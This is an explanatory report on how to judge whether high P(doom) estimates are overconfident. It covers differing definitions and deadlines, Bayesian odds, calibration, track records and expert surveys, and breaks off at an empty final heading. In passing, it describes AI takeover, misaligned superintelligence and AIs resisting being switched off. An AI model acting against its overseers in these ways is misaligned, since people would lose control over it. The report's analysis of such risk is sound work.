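# When a high P(doom) can fairly be called overconfident, and what the criticism must show

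## What a high estimate claims, and what "overconfident" can mean

P(doom) is a person's probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) means the probability of X. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write it this way, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. For years hardly anyone outside that community used the term. Journalists started using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several eminent researchers began to warn of the danger.

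P(doom) reflects a worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and nobody yet knows how to make sure it would have the goals its makers intend. If it pursued goals they did not intend and would reject, which researchers call misalignment, people might be unable to stop it. Most people who use the term P(doom) also count catastrophes that humans cause with the help of AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that no standard method exists for calculating P(doom). Each estimate sums up one person's views on how fast AI will advance, how hard it is to align and how well institutions will respond.

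Some people who have worked on this question for decades put P(doom) at 90% or more, which this report calls a high estimate. The most common reply is that such a number is overconfident. People use that word to make at least four criticisms, which need different evidence, and one of them is about the person giving the estimate rather than about AI.

### Who holds which estimate

The most extreme figure in wide circulation comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Business Insider, citing his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, reports it as a 99.9% chance of human extinction within the next hundred years. But in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman introduces him as someone at "99.99 and many more nines percent", which implies less than a tenth of the chance of survival that 99.9% does. When Fridman asks for the probability,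 Yampolskiy first asks, "What's the timeframe?" Fridman says "a hundred years", and Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because people would have to get the most complex software ever written right on the first try and then keep it free of bugs for a century.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. In a September 2025 New York Times profile, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, the reporter Kevin Roose recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. Roose does not say when they met, but by the time of the profile Yudkowsky had lost patience with giving such estimates and told him, "Stop making up these numbers."

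Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. He told The Times of London that the probability of extinction was "at least 95%". PanARMENIAN.Net's *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* attaches the condition "if current trends continue" to that figure. The Russian news agency TASS opens its report on the same interview with the 95% figure but without the condition.

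Most other public figures give far lower estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, up to 20% for Elon Musk, and 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Roose's own estimate is 5% to 10%, and the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 5%. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book at length, estimates 2.6%. The lowest estimates in Grey and Segerie's list, which they compiled from other lists, are less than 0.01% from the AI scientist Yann LeCun and zero from the investor Marc Andreessen.

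### The event and the deadline

These numbers are estimates for different events, so comparing them directly can't show who is right. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an unnamed alignment researcher puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by 2100 at 85%. The researcher would seem moderate if asked only about extinction, but close to Soares if asked only about disempowerment.

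Paul Christiano, who used to run the Alignment Research Center, separates these events more carefully than most. He gives 22% to an AI takeover, and 20% to most humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* splits that 20% into 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gives 46% to his widest category, that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI. Grey and Segerie's list gives his estimate only as "46%". A critic who took that for a probability of extinction would be attacking a claim Christiano never made.

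Takeover can also happen without extinction. Yampolskiy describes futures in which people stay alive and safe but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo". Such futures count as doom under the definition used here, but not under a narrower one limited to extinction.

Deadlines matter as much, and many estimates have none. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Tim Harford reported in the Financial Times. Yampolskiy's estimate is 99.9% over a century. If we crudely assume that the risk is the same in every decade until the catastrophe happens, 10% a decade comes to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over a century, and 99.9% over a century comes to about 50% a decade. The two estimates are then much closer than 10% and 99.9% suggest. The risk need not be constant (Yampolskiy plainly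 expects it to grow as the systems improve), but comparing the estimates requires some assumption about how it changes over time.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | human extinction | 100 years | none given | Business Insider |
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter | none given | none given | DT Next |
| Soares | at least 95% | human extinction | none given | current trends continue | PanARMENIAN.Net |
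| Unnamed researcher | 85% | permanent disempowerment | 2100 | none given | AI Impacts |
| Unnamed researcher | 25% | human extinction | 2100 | none given | AI Impacts |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | none given | Axios |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | none given | Harford |

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

Finally, most of these reports don't state what the estimate is conditional on. A conditional estimate is the probability of doom given that something else happens. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim, and the book's full sentence makes the narrower claim that everyone dies if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, insists that the claim is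 conditional in his long reply to Bentham's Bulldog's review. Yudkowsky and Soares call the title claim "an easy call", but they don't say that about whether humanity will build superintelligence soon.

To get from a conditional estimate to an unconditional one takes a second number. Write D for doom and B for the building of superintelligence by roughly present methods. Then

P(D) = P(D given B) × P(B) + P(D given not B) × P(not B).

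Someone who holds the title claim at 95%, and thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody builds it, gets a 57% chance of doom by that route (0.95 × 0.60). If doom has a 5% chance in the other 40% of cases, through some other kind of AI or human misuse, that adds two points, for a total of 59%. That is alarming, but it is not a high estimate. Without any risk from other routes, a person with a 95% conditional estimate would have to be about 95% sure that somebody will build superintelligence in this way to reach 90% unconditionally.

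A critic who objects that governments may ban the technology is disputing P(B), not the book's conditional thesis. Harms is scathing about this objection. MIRI's main hope is a global ban, so he thinks the possibility of stopping is a reason to stop, not a reassurance. He has a point, but only about the conditional claim. Someone who states an unconditional 95% also needs to argue that nobody will stop, and the book's case for its title doesn't include that argument. The distinction matters very little for Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks there is a 90% chance that people will eventually build superintelligent agents. His 2.6% estimate rises to about 2.9% if they do. He and Soares disagree almost entirely about what happens after that.

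It can also be unclear what conditions an estimate assumes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* considers how likely doom is if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques. The commenter objects that people will use whatever techniques exist at the time, and that a good part of the disagreement is over whether those will be safe enough. A person could therefore give 95% for doom with present techniques and a much lower figure for doom on our present course, and listeners will mix the two up. Christiano, for example, gave 15% to a takeover by AI systems that humans build, but about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it.

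### Bayes' rule in odds form

With the event fixed, one can ask how much it takes to get to a given number. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1; 95% is 95 to 5, or 19 to 1; 5% is 1 to 19. The probability before a body of evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The rule is then a multiplication:

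posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the claim's probability unchanged, however striking it is.

Take somebody who began at 5% and now holds 95%. The odds have gone from 1/19 to 19, so the evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of 19 × 19 = 361. Everything this person has learned, taken together, must be 361 times more probable in a world headed for doom than in one that is not. Somebody who began at 50% needs a ratio of only 19 to reach the same place. The ratios for some other journeys:

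| Prior | to reach 90% | to reach 95% | to reach 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 1,881 | 19,701 |
| 5% | 171 | 361 | 3,781 |
| 20% | 36 | 76 | 796 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 199 |

High estimates can be further apart than their percentages make them look. Moving from 95% to 99.5%, roughly from Soares's figure to Yudkowsky's, adds only four and a half percentage points but takes enough evidence to multiply the odds by more than 10. Moving from 90% to 99% takes more evidence (a factor of 11) than moving from 20% to 70% (a factor of a little over 9). So it can be reasonable to accept somebody's estimate of 90% but object to one of 99.9%, even though both mean "almost certainly" in conversation.

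A ratio of 361 can come from several weak pieces of evidence. Their ratios multiply if the pieces are independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one piece tells you nothing more about the next. Nine such pieces, each twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, give a ratio of 512. Someone can therefore reach a high estimate without having seen anything that looks like proof. They can also reach one by mistake if they count nine pieces as independent when all of them derive from one underlying fact, since together those pieces are worth only about as much as that fact.

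### Calibration

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen, over many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls 200 events 95% likely, about 190 of them happen. A forecaster whose "95%" events happen only 80% of the time is overconfident in the sense psychologists and forecasting researchers usually mean.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot show it. Suppose we want to know whether a forecaster's 95% calls come true 95% of the time or only 80% of the time. If one predicted event happens, then by the odds rule the odds shift towards good calibration by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift towards overconfidence by a factor of four, but a well-calibrated forecaster will still miss one such call in twenty on average. Twenty unrelated calls can give stronger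 evidence, since four misses among them would favour overconfidence by about 16 to 1.

Doom is a single question, and if doom means extinction, nobody would be alive to score a forecast that came true. Harford recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert forecasts, which was to define the event so that anyone can check it, set a deadline, and wait. Harford notes that when the forecast is the death of all humans, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". The only high estimates of extinction that anyone can score are the ones that failed, so high estimates will look overconfident to survivors whether or not they were. Disempowerment is different, since people would be alive to notice it. A conditional forecast such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" can't be tested at all if nobody builds superintelligence.

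Some writers conclude that the numbers are meaningless. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a person who gives a 15% chance of AI wiping out humanity seems to be making a statement about the world but is not. On this view, probabilities are indispensable where people can calibrate them against outcomes over time, as doctors could with COVID hospitalisation rates. Estimates of AI wiping out humanity can't be calibrated this way, and those given by AI researchers range from 0% to 99%, which is some reason to doubt the researchers' judgment.

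The disagreement is embarrassing, and it is a reason not to take anyone's estimate on trust. But the conclusion goes too far, because an estimate that nobody can score can still be checked for consistency. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 95% if the AI in question is built, and the chance that it will be built at 60%, is committed to an overall chance of at least 57%. If they then give an overall estimate of 20%, at least one of their three numbers must be wrong. Critics can also ask what evidence justified moving the estimate from its starting point. Without a score, though, they can't settle the matter simply by pointing to a track record.

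### Four charges under one word

In his review, Bentham's Bulldog called Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident several times. Harms answered that Bentham's Bulldog was arguably more confident than they were. He puts doom at 2.6%, which makes him 97.4% sure that there will be no such catastrophe, a more extreme position than the average expert's.

In the comments, one reader asked Harms to imagine somebody announcing a 55% chance that an obscure AI blogger will win the 2028 presidential election. Everyone would call that wildly overconfident, and it would be a weak defence to say that 55% is about as unconfident as a probability can be. The estimate is overconfident because it is so far from any sensible prior. If the prior is one in ten million, reaching 55% requires a likelihood ratio of about twelve million. Another reader wanted to use "confidence" only for how narrow a person's error bars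 are. The Bulldog had said that he was very uncertain, so on this usage he was less confident at 2.6% than Yudkowsky and Soares, who seemed to allow almost no spread around their claim. Harms had taken "confidence" to mean degree of certainty. After the presidential example, he granted the point and said he would ask the Bulldog what he had meant.

So people who had all read the same review closely used "overconfident" in three senses, and a fourth is in general use. A critic who shows that an estimate is overconfident in one sense has not shown that it is overconfident in the others.

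A critic may mean that the estimate is **too near 100%**, because nobody should be that sure of anything so hard to foresee. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%, assuming transformative AI arrived soon. As his range implies, the objection also applies to low estimates. If the subject is too uncertain for 95%, it is too uncertain for 2.6%, and LeCun's figure is much harder to defend than either. But many claims deserve a number near 100%, such as the claim that the obscure blogger will lose, and Yudkowsky thinks his does too. When Roose asked whether recent research had changed his mind, he compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about "rocks falling off cliffs". The comparison may well be a bad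 one, but a critic has to show that it is, and the height of the number alone doesn't show it.

An estimate can be called overconfident because it is **too far from a reasonable prior**. This is probably what most people mean when they recoil at a "95% chance that everyone dies". But people disagree about what a reasonable prior for AI would be. A passage on the political writer Richard Hanania's site gives two opposing arguments. One is that none of a hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. The other is that on about a dozen occasions a species of the human line gave rise to a more intelligent one, which wiped out its predecessor every time, so the base rate is about 100%.

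Laplace's rule of succession gives rough numbers for this. It estimates a probability from a run of cases by dividing the number of hits plus one by the number of cases plus two. No disasters in a hundred inventions gives a prior of 1/102, and getting from there to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 1,919. Twelve extinctions out of twelve gives 13/14, or 93%, and from there a ratio of about 1.5 is enough. Neither prior deserves much trust, because the inventions were not rival species and the extinct species were not inventions. But the exercise shows that the criticism "too far from the prior" is incomplete until the critic names the prior and defends it. The same applies to criticism of low estimates. From a prior of 5%, LeCun's figure of under 0.01% needs evidence at least 526 times more probable if doom is not coming than if it is, which is a larger update than Soares's estimate needs from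 the same prior.

To call a forecaster **badly calibrated** is to say that things they call 95% likely happen much less often than that, which takes a record of many forecasts to show. Such a record would be a reason to discount whatever the forecaster says next, but it wouldn't weaken their argument. Harms calls this kind of criticism ad hominem and correctly says that it has no bearing on the book's thesis. A reader who can't judge the argument, though, needs the record to decide how much weight to give Soares's word.

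A high estimate can be called overconfident because it is held too rigidly or given too narrow a range. Two people can both say 95% but differ in how easily they would change their estimate. Someone who has thought about the question for a week might drop to 60% after reading a good paper, while someone who has heard every objection many times expects to hear nothing new. Critics may say that the second person ignores evidence, or that he claims more precision than he can have.

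A high estimate limits how much someone can expect to change her mind. If her probabilities are coherent, her estimate today equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she expects new evidence to lower or raise her estimate on average, she should already have changed it. Suppose she says 95% but also sees a one in four chance that next year's research will bring her down to 50%. Even if she rises to 100% in every other case, the average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 100% = 87.5%, so she cannot coherently hold 95%. At 95%, she can allow at most a one in ten chance of falling to 50% or lower; at 99.5%, at most one in a hundred. People with high estimates therefore have to expect that they will probably not change their minds by much, and it is unfair to criticize them separately for expecting this. Critics can fairly ask whether they do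 change their estimates when something happens that they had said was unlikely.

A wide range around a low estimate doesn't guard against overconfidence either. In any single decision, a person who says "2.6%, but I'm very unsure" will act the same as a person who just says "2.6%". The uncertainty matters later, when it affects how much they revise the estimate in response to new evidence.

### Prior, evidence or weighing

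Probability theory alone usually can't show that someone is overconfident. It requires that a person's probabilities be coherent and that she revise them by Bayes' rule, but almost any posterior meets those requirements given a suitable prior. Suppose two people agree on every fact and agree that the facts have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of doom. If one began at 83%, she ends at 95%. If the other began at about 1.3%, he ends at 5%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The exceptions are priors of exactly 0%, which is Andreessen's figure, or 100%, which are worth avoiding because no evidence can change them.

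A critic therefore has to say where the fault lies, which is easier if we divide the estimate into its inputs and its update. The inputs are the prior, the facts taken as evidence and, if the estimate was built from steps, the probability given to each step. The update is how the person gets from prior to posterior, meaning how much weight they give each piece of evidence and whether they count any of it twice.

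Suppose the person who went from 5% to 95% did so on two bodies of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 19. One critic says she should have started at 1%, which would bring her to 78% on the same evidence. A second shows that one of the two bodies of evidence rests on a report that turned out to be false, and without it she is at 50%. A third accepts the reports as true but shows that the second body of evidence merely restates the first, which also leaves her at 50%. A fourth agrees that both are real and separate but thinks each deserves a ratio of 5 rather than 19, which puts her at 57%.

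All four critics could have begun with "you're overconfident", but that alone would have given her nothing to act on. Once they explain what they mean, she knows whether to defend her starting point, check a report, trace where her evidence came from, or reconsider how surprising that evidence would have been in a safe world. The second and third critics both arrive at 50%, and she can't tell from the number alone which of them is right.

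AI Impacts' interview with an unnamed researcher shows how easily a critic can aim at the wrong part of a high estimate. The researcher puts the chance of disempowerment at 85%, but agrees that the details of what present AI systems can do don't matter much to this view. The estimate rests on a general picture in which change is inevitable, our descendants will become alien to us in any case, and AI speeds all of this up. Showing that this year's models are less capable than people think would therefore barely change the estimate. The researcher also grants that the evidence is weaker and more speculative than what normally justifies expensive policies, and gives three reasons for believing it anyway, each of which a critic could examine: a good personal record of calibration, the accomplishments of others who agree, and the poor quality of the counterarguments.

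Harms argues that all such criticism is difficult because outsiders seldom know which experiences and priors led to an estimate. He says Bentham's Bulldog has "approximately no knowledge" of those behind Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, which came from years of looking for a way to align superintelligence and not finding one. Their book is a short introduction, and Harms thinks a layman who finishes it as pessimistic as they are has made an error.

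This concession means that the same 95% can be overconfident for a reader but not for an author, because overconfidence depends on the evidence a person has. A critic who has only the book is right to stop well short of 95%, and can't be expected to go higher until he can examine the rest of the evidence behind the estimate. He may also fairly ask how strong that evidence is. A small group's failure to solve a problem is what one would expect if nobody can solve it in time, but it is also more or less what one would expect if the problem is merely hard. How strongly the failure supports the first explanation over the second depends on how much more likely the failure would be under the first.

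## Checking the estimate against track records and other people's estimates

Few of the people who hear Soares's 95% will ever examine the evidence behind it, but they can still check how often the confident predictions of people like Soares and Yudkowsky have come true, and what other informed people estimate. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, which means judging a claim by the record of similar claims or similar people, while the inside view judges it by its own argument. Neither check examines the argument for doom, so people can use them without being able to follow it, though those who have followed it closely tend to find them irritating.

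### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) is the best-known check of this kind. Yudkowsky had recently written that the most humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity", and Garfinkel took him to mean a virtually 100% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, worried that newcomers were adopting this number out of respect for Yudkowsky. He used six examples to argue that Yudkowsky's estimate deserves no more weight than that of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the question, though he didn't argue that AI is safe.

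Two of them are failed predictions. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute started a programming language for this purpose, Flare, and claimed in its documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

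Another example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that rewrites its own code and soon takes over the world. When Hanson pressed him on the economic effects, he allowed that output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, though only late in the process, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel calls this prediction overconfident and very likely to fail. AI progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson had stressed. But Hanson had also praised CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

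Two more of Garfinkel's examples concern arguments rather than events. He says Yudkowsky treated the case for AI risk as close to decisive in the early 2010s, when by his own recollection he put doom at around 50%, and later leaned on "coherence arguments", which are meant to predict how an advanced AI will behave from a theorem about consistent preferences. Garfinkel thinks both sets of arguments had serious gaps. He may be right, but a reader who is checking the track record because she can't judge the arguments can't use these examples. To count them as errors, she would have to judge the arguments herself or defer to Garfinkel.

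Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has disavowed his work from before 2003 but, as far as Garfinkel knows, has not drawn any lesson from it about his own forecasting.

The nanotechnology prediction is the most damaging of the six because it is so much like the present one, which also predicts near-certain doom, soon, from a technology that doesn't exist yet. It is also the oldest, and Garfinkel concedes that it might be unfair to bring up something a 20-year-old wrote. But he knows a lot of people in their early twenties, and he expects how they think now to predict how they will think later.

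He also admits that he cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He defends the selection by saying that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. Yudkowsky had a later success in an exchange that began in late 2021, when he and Christiano each gave a probability that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. By the odds rule, that result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence.

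The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Garfinkel in the comments. He thinks a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. Over the previous decade, the people around Garfinkel had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views, and Ngo found that more telling than anything on the list. Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. This seems right, and Ngo partly concedes it, saying there is a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. The dispute over a high estimate is about the size of the danger, and someone can be the first to notice a danger and still be badly wrong about its size.

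### How long a record has to be

Suppose we want evidence of 20 to 1 before we say whether Yudkowsky's 95% predictions come true 95% of the time or only 80%. As in the earlier example, a hit counts for good calibration by a factor of 1.19 and a miss counts against it by a factor of 4. If he is right only 80% of the time, the shift per forecast, in natural logarithms, averages

0.2 × ln 4 − 0.8 × ln 1.19 ≈ 0.14.

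Since ln 20 is about 3, a typical run of forecasts reaches 20 to 1 after 21 or 22 of them. If he really is right 95% of the time, the evidence builds more slowly, at about 0.094 per forecast, and it takes about 32. For a person who says 99.5%, it takes nearly 90 forecasts to show at 20 to 1 that such predictions come true 99.5% of the time rather than 95%.

A usable track record would have to consist of unrelated forecasts with clear terms and stated probabilities, and the scorer would have to include all of them or at least a fair sample. Nobody has compiled such a record for Yudkowsky or Soares. Most of the old predictions on Garfinkel's list had no stated probability.

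Two failed forecasts are much weaker evidence of overconfidence if a critic picked them from a long record. Suppose Yudkowsky had made only two forecasts at 95% in his life, and both had failed. That would favour overconfidence by 16 to 1, if an overconfident forecaster is one who is right 80% of the time when he says 95%. Now suppose he has made 40. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss two of them on average and has a 60% chance of missing at least two, while the overconfident one is almost certain to miss at least two. A critic who goes looking for two misses and finds them therefore has evidence of only about 1.7 to 1. The figure of 40 is made up, but the real number is surely well above two, since Yudkowsky has been writing about the future for more than 25 years.

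Even proving a forecaster overconfident from his track record would achieve less than critics might hope. Suppose a critic scores a hundred of his forecasts and proves that events he gives a 95% chance happen only 80% of the time. An outsider who would otherwise have accepted his 95% P(doom) should now lower it to 80%, which no longer counts as a high estimate but would hardly reassure her.

### Whether skill on short questions carries over

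Some people do have long forecasting records. Tetlock's forecasting tournaments identified a small group, the superforecasters, who did far better than others, mostly on questions about things like elections, wars and prices that resolved within about a year. If forecasting skill is general, their estimates of P(doom) should count for a lot.

Superforecasters look up base rates, distrust vivid stories and change their minds in small steps, and these habits ought to help with any question. But they developed these habits on questions with plenty of precedents and quick feedback, and the question of doom has neither. They also do well partly by betting that things will stay much as they are, a rule that is much less reliable over eighty years than over six months.

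In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave probabilities for various catastrophes, argued over them for months and revised them. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and about 3% among the AI experts, both far below 95%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports only the AI experts' figure.

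The tournament also included short-term questions about AI, and by the summer of 2025 enough of them had resolved for the institute to score them. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the AI experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the AI experts had given 8.6%. On that one question, Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" was better than the superforecasters' estimate, and about seven times as high.

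This doesn't show that 0.38% is too low. A person can underestimate how fast AI is coming and still be right that it won't kill everyone. But an outsider's main reason to prefer the superforecasters' number was their forecasting skill, and that skill had transferred poorly to AI over just three years. Very low estimates also need a longer record than high ones. It takes about 160 resolved forecasts at 0.38% to show, at odds of 20 to 1, that such events happen that rarely rather than 3% of the time.

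In a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put it at 20%. They read and discussed each other's arguments for weeks, but neither side moved much. The two groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the roughly 20-point gap between them by about one percentage point.

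That result makes it harder to settle the matter by comparing track records. If the participants expect the next few years to provide so little evidence about doom, then forecasting those years well or badly is weak evidence of whether someone is right about doom. Yudkowsky's defenders can therefore use this point against Garfinkel as easily as Yudkowsky's critics can use it against the Olympiad result.

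The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the April and May 2026 round of the institute's current panel, which puts new questions every month to AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and proven forecasters. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, on a demanding definition that requires AI to beat all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Someone who accepts 2050 as the median can't coherently put the chance that AI of this kind kills everyone by 2050 above about 50%, however dangerous she thinks it would be. Someone who puts that chance at 95% has to disagree with the panel about when such AI will arrive, as well as about how dangerous it will be.

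That spring the institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. In an article that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026, Bloomberg calls the institute's polling the best effort of its kind. Bloomberg's answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows. Its second-best answer is that AI probably won't, though the odds are worryingly high.

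### What AI researchers answer

The largest collection of other people's estimates comes from the surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In the survey's simplest question on the subject, 1,321 of them estimated the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

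AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six venues in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

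Researchers' median estimate of doom doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. If a few respondents in every hundred had written 5% instead, the median would have risen much less, or not at all.

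The quartiles and mean of the December 2024 answers limit how many of these researchers can hold a high estimate themselves. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, with the top quarter running up to 100%. If everybody gave the lowest answer that the quartiles allow, the average would be 9%. Raising one respondent from 25% to 90% adds 65 points to the total, so at most about 14% of them can have said 90% or more without pushing the mean above 18.3%. The real share is probably a good deal smaller. So at least six in seven of these researchers think an estimate of 90% or more is too high.

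| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | not given |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | extinction from AI | 2100 | about 3% | not given |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none | 10% | 18.3% |

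Soares could fairly answer that the median researcher hasn't heard his argument, and so hasn't rejected it. The respondents know how to build AI systems, but few of them study what would happen if such systems became much smarter than people. Of 111 AI experts who answered a survey published in 2025, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to take some of the same steps toward them, such as preventing themselves from being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

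The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment that results from humans failing to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself, yet the median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. In the 2024 round, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines are 50% likely to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this kind of framing effect among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Answers that move by 56 years when the question mentions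 occupations don't reflect a settled view that an outsider can simply adopt.

The same review warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. Other critics suspect the opposite, because worried researchers may be keener to answer questions about extinction and because AI Impacts is concerned with that risk. Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method in October 2025 because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate it. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring. But the 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish much less at the venues where AI Impacts found the names for its sample.

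Some of those people have given estimates in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are several times the median researcher's answer but are still below 90%. People who speak up during an alarm are also not a representative sample of their colleagues.

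Self-selection can shift survey estimates a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a Harvard event about AI risk, using a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

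People who are closer to the subject tend to give higher numbers. This may be because studying the arguments convinces people, in which case the outsider should lean towards those who have studied them the most. Or it may be because people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject, in which case she shouldn't. The sceptical superforecasters in the institute's follow-up are some evidence for the second explanation, because they spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their estimates. But there were only 11 of them, and most had said beforehand that the risk was tiny.

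Some surveys that look relevant to P(doom) measure something else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds, and they gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030. The study counts more than a million deaths, or financial losses above $100 billion, as a catastrophe, so a bad enough series of cyberattacks would qualify.

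### Combining estimates that disagree

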